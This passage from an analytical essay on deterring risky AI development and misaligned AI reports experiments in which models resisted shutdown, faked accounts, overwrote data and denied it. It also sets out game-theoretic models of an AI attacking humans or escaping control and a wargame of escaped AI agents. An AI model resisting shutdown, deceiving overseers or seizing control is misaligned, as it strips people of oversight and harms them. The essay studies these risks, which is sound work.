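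Tan proposes a penalty that only the leader would pay. A developer would have to post collateral before deploying AGI, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because the follower pays nothing, the penalty does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it must be 2D for the leader to take account of the harm to both states. In the earlier example, where D is 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5. He accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, but a smaller sum would still help.

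His formula overstates the amount needed. It multiplies the penalty by 1 − π, as if the leader paid only when its AI turned out to be misaligned. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the collateral, as he proposes, 40 is enough to raise the threshold to 62.5. The leader could still be unable to afford that if D is enormous, but penalising the careless act takes less collateral than penalising only the accident.

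People may not respond to a private penalty as smoothly as the formula suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when that risk could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%. They were more likely to choose one after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, and the evidence on falling behind was weaker. A government has advisers and far more at stake than a volunteer, but it might also care more about its rival's position than about the exact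 size of a penalty.

Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share AGI's value with the follower. If the follower received 40% in the same example, the threshold would again be 62.5. With an equal split, neither state would gain by being first. A treaty could require the winner to share, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might ignore it.

Kapelko objects that both remedies need an authority that can coerce states, and none exists. He suggests a voluntary body that would help AI companies share resources and would spend the fees it collects on safety research. But sharing resources would also speed up development, and he accepts that the plan could backfire if the safety research also made AI more capable.

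### Sabotage as the penalty

Rivals can sabotage a project without any world government. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state whose project poses an unacceptable risk in any rival's view, including the risk of losing control of the AI, can expect sabotage. Sabotage has two of the advantages of Tan's collateral, since the loss falls mainly on the developer and comes before any disaster.

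Haste is also easier to deter than a bid for superintelligence altogether, because a hasty developer has an attractive alternative, which is to proceed carefully. Suppose haste raises its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 70%. If rivals leave careful projects alone, a 29% chance that they will stop a hasty one is enough to make care the better choice. In the earlier example, where the bidder's only alternative was to give up, sabotage needed a 91% chance of success for the threat of it alone to deter the bid.

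Like any threat, this one is weaker if rivals also carry it out against developers who comply. If rivals stop 30% of careful projects, they must stop more than half of hasty ones to make rushing a worse choice than being careful. If they stop both at the same rate, rushing remains the better choice for a developer at any rate below 100%.

Under MAIM, a rival that fears domination is unlikely to spare a project for being careful, because better safety does little to reduce that fear. The threat then penalises developers more for ambition than for carelessness. Rivals could change this by promising to spare projects that pass agreed tests and share control or benefits with those rivals.

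Those making the threats would also have to recognise carelessness. "Too little testing" is a poor red line, since even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic, found much of the evidence about the company's progress ambiguous. It would be easier to check whether a developer had skipped an agreed test or refused an inspection. Even then, a threat can't make people avoid a mistake they don't know they are making. OpenAI's staff, for example, didn't know they were making one when the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. But a threat may give developers a reason to monitor their systems more closely.

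Spying might discourage haste with fewer drawbacks than sabotage. If a follower can steal enough of the leader's work to capture 30% of the value of AGI, the threshold in Tan's model rises from 12.5 to about 31. Gan finds a similar effect when companies publish every advance immediately, because then no company can get ahead. But theft also spreads a dangerous system to a second state.

### How the threat could make accidents more likely

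A developer hurrying to finish before an attack may skip its safety tests. If rivals have a 10% chance each month of stopping a twelve-month project, the project has a 28% chance of finishing. Skipping its four months of safety tests raises that chance to 43%. Without the threat, skipping them would only save time. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18-month race, when a developer would be most tempted to hurry.

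A successful attack could also encourage haste by putting the leading developer behind. If the delay is short, the victim may drop safety tests to make up lost time, and a rival that has just caught up may work faster to take the lead.

The threat of attack could reduce secrecy or increase it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to become more open in order to avoid attack. A developer whose records would reassure its rivals has reason to share them, and its openness would make a silent developer look suspicious. But sharing records of a near-accident could invite sabotage. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident that other companies could learn from. It might not have done so if a foreign government could have treated the report as grounds for an attack.

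Secrecy also makes it harder for competitors to restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. When the danger is moderate and the delay is long enough, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. A threat of sabotage that drives projects into hiding could therefore end restraint that was already working.

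Safety research often uses the same chips and models as the rest of the project, so sabotage can harm it directly. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. He assumes that half of what researchers learn requires no dedicated computing power, so if an attack removed all the computing power for safety, a year's work would still reduce the danger by about 40%. A pause imposed by sabotage may therefore do less for safety than an agreed pause of the same length.

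The risk of an accident also depends on the method of attack. A power cut leaves the models and research records intact, so the safety team can resume its work once the power returns. Secretly corrupting a model during training is more dangerous, because the developer may then use a system that behaves in ways its tests did not reveal. A rival that mainly fears an accident should avoid that kind of sabotage, even though it is easier to deny than an attack on a power station.

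## Misaligned AI systems: whether they can be deterred

If testing misses a serious flaw, people may learn only later that an AI system is pursuing goals nobody intended. Threatening the developer does little good once the developer can no longer correct the system, so a threat would have to change the system's own behavior.

### What a threat against an AI needs

People can deter an AI system only if it has something to lose, but it doesn't have to be conscious or feel fear. A system that pursues a goal over time usually has something to lose, because it would do worse at that goal if someone switched it off. The system must also understand the threat and expect to fare better by holding back. Finally, people must be able to work out which system has misbehaved and act against it.

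Today's models easily understand written threats, but they have reason to doubt them. Researchers often test models with invented emergencies, so a capable system might mistake a real threat for another test.

Copying makes an AI system harder to eliminate and gives it less to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. Deleting one copy then harms that decision-maker very little. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, and the outcomes are independent. Their chance of deleting every copy is about 90% if there are ten, 37% if there are a hundred, and 0.004% if there are a thousand. Any copy they miss can start copying itself again.

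Concealment weakens the link between what a system does and what happens to it. A system that hides its misconduct avoids the penalty. Hidden intentions also make it hard to reward restraint, because a system that has given up on attacking looks the same as one waiting for a better moment.

If an AI system has a decisive advantage over people, they have nothing to threaten it with. Salib and Goldstein think that people can switch off weak systems and can do nothing about extremely powerful ones, so deterrence matters only for the wide range in between. They consider current systems weak, but that may not be true for long, given how quickly AI models have improved at breaking into well-protected networks.

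Attacks by rival states face the same limits. If a misaligned system runs only in its developer's data centres, destroying them stops it. Once copies have spread, an attack destroys some of the hardware but leaves the system running elsewhere. It may also destroy the computers the developer's staff were using to study the system for weaknesses. Later attacks could still slow the copies' work, but a rival that waits for proof of a loss of control may miss its chance to stop the system.

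### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between humans and an AI of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with theirs. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from interfering.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
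|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

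The numbers are made up, but the order of the payoffs rests on an argument about companies. A developer gains by replacing a partly misaligned system with one that serves the developer better. The law treats the system as the developer's property, and the police and courts would help the developer if the system resisted. A new law threatening AI systems with penalties would change nothing, because the system already expects people to shut it down however it behaves. Similarly, a criminal who already faces execution has little to fear from committing another crime.

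How well the prisoner's dilemma fits depends on the AI's goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to a common argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown. A system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh the advantages of staying on. A global catastrophe would also interfere with many goals. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

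### When a threat of shutdown provokes an attack

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a self-interested system would fight. The system earns 1 in every period that it runs. It values each period γ times as much as the one before, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period. If it confronts them, it pays a cost C once and is then safe for good. The two choices are worth:

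Cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 to the system and confronting is worth 99 − C, where C is what the system loses by confronting. The system therefore confronts if C is less than about 49.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but a threat is usually meant to make a system worry that its attack will fail. Suppose instead that a failed takeover ends in permanent shutdown and that attempting one has no other downside. The last column of this table shows how likely success must be before the system prefers to try.

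| Chance that people shut down a cooperating system, per period | Value of cooperating | A certain takeover is worthwhile if it costs less than | A free but risky takeover is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

An off-switch can therefore deter a system from attacking or give it a reason to attack, depending on when people use it. If people shut down almost no systems except those that attack, a system has reason to attack only when it is very likely to win. If they often shut down cooperative systems too, attacking looks better than waiting even when the chance of success is small.

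This is a problem for mutual assured AI malfunction, because a rival that threatens to wreck a data centre threatens the system inside however well that system behaves. If rivals have a 10% chance each month of destroying the project and the system has nowhere else to run, the system is in the bottom row of the table, where a one-in-ten chance of escape is worth taking. The threat might make the developer more careful but also give a misaligned system a reason to escape early. This matters only if the system is far-sighted and knows about the threat, but a system that helps to run the developer's security probably would know.

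Short-sighted systems are much safer in this model. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, a system never fights, even if fighting carries no penalty and its risk of shutdown is 50% in every period. But Saklakov notes that such a system might be bad at long tasks, which are the ones companies most want to automate.

Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the system and shutting it down first. If the system would lose by confronting them, there is a peaceful equilibrium in which people trust it, it cooperates, and neither gains by changing course. There is also a hostile equilibrium, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. If the system would lose nothing by confronting people, only the hostile equilibrium remains. Good values could make confrontation unattractive to the system, but people would also have to know it had them. Saklakov argues that checking a complex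 system's incentives could take an impractical amount of computation. People who can't check these incentives may shut down a harmless system, and a system that expects this has more reason to fight.

### What people could offer

Promising not to delete an AI is one way to make cooperation safer for it. Salib and Goldstein tried this in their game by giving AI systems a legal right against needless shutdown, while still letting people put them to work. An AI that obeys then gets a payoff of 1,500, and the humans who use it get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so peace becomes stable.

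That peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can work. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, but there is only 3,999 to divide. The promise is also hard to believe, because people must give something up every day to keep it. And if they expect AI systems to grow stronger, they have a reason to break the promise while they can still win.

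Salib and Goldstein would rather let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a vaccine in exchange for computing power, for example, and either side could sue if the other cheated. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking, and trade can go on indefinitely. They point to evidence that commerce reduces violence between people, such as less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other.

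The calculation ignores the chance that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only mean more trades were needed, but a discounted series of trades has a maximum value, however long it lasts. If there is a 99.9% chance after each trade that another will follow, the whole series is worth 3,000 on average, and attacking is still better. For trade to be better, that chance would have to exceed 99.94%, though larger gains from each trade would lower this threshold.

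Even when trade is worth more than conquest, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides may still attack out of mistrust. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should cooperate only if it thinks the humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights while AI systems are still weak. Giving up some control before they have to would be a sacrifice that shows people mean to cooperate.

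Trade also makes penalties useful again. An AI with money and contracts can lose them, so courts could fine it or ban it from some kinds of business, with small penalties for small offences. An off-switch that works only some of the time would also help, because it would keep an attack risky for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over, which could hurt the AI far more than it hurt people. A chip shortage would affect every copy of the AI at once, unlike the deletion of a single copy.

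All of this requires the AI to keep needing people. If chips are what limits its work, it may pay people to maintain its servers even after it could do the job better itself, because its computing time is too valuable to spend on maintenance. If energy is the limit, the AI competes with people for something they need to live, and it would do better to take the energy. Trade could also make the AI rich enough to stop needing anyone. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without supervision, but an AI that can hide its copies may be able to hide these activities too.

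They don't worry much about granting rights too soon, because they expect that people would withdraw them after a serious attack. But that prospect could worry an AI. If people punished every AI system for one system's attack, a peaceful system could lose its rights through no fault of its own. People would have to show that they could tell guilty systems from innocent ones.

### What models have done when threatened

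Researchers have begun to test how AI models respond to shutdown, though mostly with models from 2025 or earlier. In the most thorough test that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

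Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs after the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models may have just been trying to finish their work. According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the test with three leading models and told them that they should shut themselves down by continuing to run the command. The models no longer resisted. They also didn't resist when the team explained that they had to shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more.

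Thorstad adds that the test covered a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The test also provides little evidence about whether the threat of shutdown restrains a model, because shutdown was due whether or not the model behaved well, so the test could show only whether that prospect provoked resistance.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, in charge of a fictional company's accounts. They told the models that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, and that they might not be closely watched. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three. Each model did the job five times. No model faked a profit in the good years, but models did so in 7 of the 20 runs in the first bad year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third.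 Some also overwrote the original data. When the researchers asked about this, three of the four models denied it even after seeing the evidence.

The threat did not restrain these models, and it may have provoked them. However, the comparison is between good years and bad ones, and a model under no threat might also have faked profits to please the board. The threat was also poorly suited to deterring fraud, because it punished losses the models could not prevent instead of the false reports that were under their control. A better test of deterrence would threaten dismissal for faking the accounts and include regular audits.

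Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas in which the ethical choice might lead to the model's shutdown. Each model wrote a thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that supposedly stayed private. GPT-5-Chat chose to save itself in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused to answer about a third of the time. Asking a model to invent a secret thought may encourage it to play a villain, so the large gap is weak evidence about what GPT-5-Chat would do with real power. The differences between models are more informative because they suggest that a model's response depends on how its company trains it.

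Researchers can also train a model to value its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes giving models extra training on answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving. Another AI then talked to them about shutdown, replacement and similar events in 36 scenarios, and a third scored how hard they argued for their survival. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model clearly argued its case but didn't refuse to shut down or deceive anyone. People have little to threaten a model with if it doesn't care about shutdown, but training it to care also gives it a reason to resist. A model that lets people turn it off is probably safer than one that behaves well because it fears being turned off.

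### An attack nobody could attribute

RAND has explored what a government might do if such a system escaped. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the American president's senior security advisers for two hours. The players included current and former officials and analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

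In the first half, a cyberattack took over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide, had begun taking over factories, and did not communicate.

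Before they knew this, the players disagreed about what to do because they suspected different culprits. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or forestall Chinese action near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to work closely and quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw that they could not do this while preparing to fight China. A wrong guess could therefore have wasted the days when the AI was easiest to contain. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

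Once the players knew they faced an AI, many thought it might be nearly impossible to stop because it had already spread so far. They discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but were unsure what would work. They also wanted experts to work out the AI's motives and how to talk to it. Without that knowledge, they could not have said what it stood to lose or what it might accept in return for stopping. When the players asked for ways to deter an aggressor, they meant other countries that might take advantage of the crisis.

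RAND's scenario assumed that the AI had already spread and would not communicate, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. All four groups also played the American side. The problem of attribution extends beyond this scenario, because a government that blames the wrong culprit may attack a country whose help it needs. Players in every run wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but it would help in a case like this only if each government believed the other when it denied responsibility for the attack.

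## Terrorists, individuals and companies

When the players in RAND's exercise suspected terrorists, they discussed building a coalition rather than deterrence. President George W. Bush's administration similarly wrote in 2002 that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. But non-state actors differ widely in what they have to lose. A terrorist group usually has political aims and supporters, while a lone attacker may have neither. An AI company has offices and bank accounts, and a government can regulate it.

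### What terrorist groups can lose

The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva argue in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005) that threats can deter terrorists. People who doubt this usually think terrorists are too irrational to weigh consequences, too committed to fear death, or too hard to find, since they have no territory to strike in return. Trager and Zagorcheva respond that groups mostly choose their methods deliberately, and that deterrence works if potential gains and losses influence them enough. They consider extreme commitment the most serious difficulty. Someone who will die for a cause doesn't fear prison, but he may fear damage to the cause. A government can often cause such damage without finding him, for example by sending military aid to the state he is fighting.

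Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines that had opened its camps to fighters from al-Qaida and the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiah. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organisations and to withdraw $30 million meant for the MILF's region. Meanwhile, the Philippine government kept negotiating with the group. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah.

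American and Philippine troops used force against a smaller group, Abu Sayyaf, that same year. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group carried out more bombings. The comparison with the MILF is imperfect because Abu Sayyaf mainly wanted ransom money, which left less to negotiate over. The MILF's cooperation also had limits. It signed a peace agreement in 2014, but the following year Philippine police tracked a leading Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker to an area where MILF fighters lived, and 44 officers died in the fighting that followed.

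The MILF had reason to comply because it could still hope for self-government. Trager and Zagorcheva compare deterrence to a bargain, in which the state must hold back if the group does. No bargain is possible with a highly committed group whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's. They think few groups fit this description and that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaida did.

A state facing many groups may lack the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it threaten to concentrate its punishment on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This could reduce ordinary terrorism, but it is a poor safeguard when a single attack could be catastrophic.

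Threats can also reach a group's financiers and suppliers, who are often less committed than its fighters. These backers are easiest to deter early, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 50 by getting caught. While the plan has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 10 to him, and a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter him. Once the chance of success reaches 80%, even certain capture would not deter him. AI could weaken early deterrence. If expert advice from an AI model raises the plan's initial chance of success from 10% to 40%, the chance of getting caught has to rise from 20% to 80% to deter him.

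### Pathogens and power grids

A group that claims to fight for a particular people already has good reason not to release a contagious pathogen, which could kill those people too. Threatening its political goals may therefore do little more to deter it from releasing one. But the threat could stop it from lending a laboratory to a more reckless group, as the MILF lent its camps.

Cyberattacks are more useful to a group with political demands, because the group can aim them at one country and stop if it gets what it wants. A state might deter the worst attacks by tolerating lesser ones. Trager and Zagorcheva describe a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They thought the agreement had generally worked, but Hezbollah and Israel went to war in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared.

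Either kind of threat depends on knowing who was responsible. Terrorists often claim their attacks for publicity, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks harder to trace. A pathogen may also spread for weeks before anybody realises that someone released it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had much to lose, including property, thousands of members and legal status as a religion. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult expected police raids within days and apparently attacked to disrupt them, so the prospect of punishment may have hastened the attack.

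Aum had also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed to kill anyone with them, partly because it lacked the skill. An AI model with expert knowledge of biology might have supplied some of that skill. Such a model could also reduce the number of accomplices a group needs, so the police would have fewer people to frighten or persuade. If each accomplice has a 10% chance of informing the police, a plot with twenty accomplices has an 88% chance of exposure, while a plot with three has a 27% chance.

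Denial works even against people whom threats don't deter. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences. But once a pathogen is spreading, a vaccine may arrive too late for many people. Operators of power grids and water systems can fix known software flaws, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some operators leave flaws unfixed for years because they can't interrupt service.

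Better protection can also push attackers towards easier targets. Trager and Zagorcheva note that al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American sites in the Middle East were better protected. They find this somewhat reassuring, because attackers would do more damage if they could easily reach the most valuable targets. It is much less reassuring when the weapon is a contagious pathogen, which can spread from a poorly guarded place to a well-guarded one.

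### People acting alone

A person acting alone has no financiers to threaten and usually no political demands that a government could partly meet. Making concessions to one would also encourage others. That leaves ordinary criminal law, which deters people who hope to enjoy what they gain, such as hackers who want a ransom. It does little to deter someone who expects to die or to escape detection.

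Identifying an attacker can be slow even when the attack needs rare skills. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

An individual might also cause a loss of control on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they warn that one person could do enormous damage by releasing a much more capable agent without safeguards.

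AI companies have one new opportunity to stop someone who plans an attack alone. He may tell nobody about it, but if he asks a company's chatbot for help, the company can refuse and report him. Checking customers' identities would make the threat of being reported more believable. But he can avoid all this by running a model on his own computer.

The danger from individuals comes mostly from their number. If a million people could cause a catastrophe and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk that year would be about 9.5%. Ten actors at 1% each would pose almost the same risk, but no government could negotiate with a million people or watch them all closely.

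### Companies and their governments

Private companies build the leading AI systems, but MAIM's threats target states. Delaney accepts that American companies make many of the key decisions themselves. He still treats the United States as a single actor because he expects its government to become more involved if China attacks.

Some of these companies now have capabilities that people used to associate with intelligence agencies. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. This was responsible, but a foreign government could reasonably suspect that the United States had gained a new way to spy on it, and would then have less reason to distinguish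 between the companies and the state.

Under international law, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it is responsible if it directs or controls the company's conduct or later adopts that conduct as its own. It can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm that it knew about. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned ships. An arbitration that ended in 1941 required Canada to pay for the damage that fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter had caused to American farmland and forests.

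The damage from the fumes was visible, whereas an intelligence recursion might look like ordinary business until very late. A government that did not know about the recursion would have a better defence than Albania had, though choosing not to look would weaken it. Even if the government were responsible, other states could generally demand that it stop the company and pay for any damage, but they could not lawfully bomb the data centre unless acting in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval. A MAIM threat against the host state therefore depends more on power than on law.

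Deterring states that sponsor terrorism is a useful comparison, because it also means threatening a government over what somebody else does. Trager and Zagorcheva expect that powerful states can deter support for large attacks, even if not for small ones, because larger attacks draw stronger responses. There were some 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998, and the United States retaliated with military force only three times. After the September 2001 attacks, it overthrew the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaida in Afghanistan. The prospect of such a response had not made the Taliban expel al-Qaida, perhaps because earlier responses had been mild.

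A government has more control over an AI company on its soil than most sponsors have over a terrorist group, since it can send inspectors or get a court order. But it also has more to lose by stopping the company, which pays taxes and may strengthen its armed forces. The timing also differs, because states usually punish sponsors after an attack, when the harm is plain, while a rival using MAIM would have to threaten the host government before the company had harmed anyone.

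The host government can deter the company directly with fines or with prison sentences for its executives. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest presuming that a developer is partly responsible if someone misuses its AI to cause great harm, which would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. As with careless development, penalties work better if they apply before the disaster.

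### The actors that threats do not reach

Deterrence that works on most actors can still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose ten actors each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and deterrence cuts the risk from eight of them by 90%.

| Actors | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ten, none deterred | 9.6% |
| Eight at 0.1% each, two still at 1% | 2.8% |
| Eight deterred completely, two still at 1% | 2.0% |
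| Eight at 0.1% each, ten at 1% | 10.3% |
| Eighteen at 0.1% each | 1.8% |

Deterrence reduces the total risk from 9.6% to 2.8%. The two undeterred actors account for about 70% of what remains, so even perfect deterrence of the other eight would only bring the total down to 2.0%. If eight more undeterred actors then gain the same capability, the total rises to 10.3%, higher than it was before anyone was deterred. In the last row, restrictions on dangerous technology cut the risk from the ten undeterred actors by 90%, which lowers the total to 1.8%.

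The 1% figure is only an illustration, and most individuals would pose a far smaller risk. But AI will probably make capabilities available to more people over time, and many of those people will be harder to deter than a state.

### Cheaper AI and open models

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score.

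If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of between five- and tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices adjusted for quality only about halved in a year. At that rate, the same work would still cost about $230,000 after two years. Zhu also finds that the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason. This seriously qualifies the projections, because an attacker needs to finish a task and gains nothing from answering test questions cheaply.

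Cheaper AI probably helps hackers more than it helps people trying to make a pathogen. AI can do much of the work of a cyberattack, but someone making a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials, even if the advice is free.

Attackers who wait also benefit from falling costs. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that the most committed groups may respond to a threat only by waiting while they prepare a larger attack. If a group delays for two years and the 13-fold trend continues, the AI it needs will cost less than a hundredth as much. Delay still helps the defenders if they use the time to prepare.

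Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that the leading public model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is larger for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Companies may have more capable unreleased models, so the full gap could be longer.

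### Chips, weights and safeguards

Threats may not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments license sales of advanced chips, record where each chip goes and inspect the buyers. Chips could also report their location and stop working if someone moved them to an unauthorized country.

Such controls would make it very hard for a terrorist group to train a leading model, but would do less to stop it from running one. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A group with a few such cards could not run thousands of agents at once, but it might need only a single model that gives good advice.

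Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting which employees can access model weights and vetting those employees more thoroughly. They worry about hackers and about insiders who might publish the weights because they believe AI should be free. Good security can keep a particular model from terrorists, but if comparable open models appear within three to seven months, it delays terrorists by roughly that long.

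Companies can also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and give verified virologists more access than anonymous customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. These defences depend on the company running the model, because someone who has the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes this weakness. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports a case in which a model's safeguards failed, though getting the advice doesn't prove that it would work.

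By late 2026, these measures can delay many would-be attackers but cannot stop them from obtaining models that were previously the best available. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the American government debated a broader ban on open weights and decided against it. Mozilla promotes open models and gives examples of their benefits, such as helping East African farmers diagnose cassava diseases offline. A ban limited to expert virology would still allow many such uses, but developers may struggle to remove one dangerous skill from a model that is good at biology in general.

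An American ban on publishing weights would achieve little alone. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than China's Kimi, so anyone who wants the most capable open model would already choose Kimi. Mazarr suggests that the American and Chinese governments coordinate against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and an agreement on publishing weights would be a natural part of that.

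Deterrence could help enforce such an agreement. A government may never find the person who would misuse a model, but it can find the company that wants to publish it, and that company has a business to lose. This fits Trager and Zagorcheva's advice to threaten the more visible and less committed participants early. Like sabotage, deterrence works only before the model is published.

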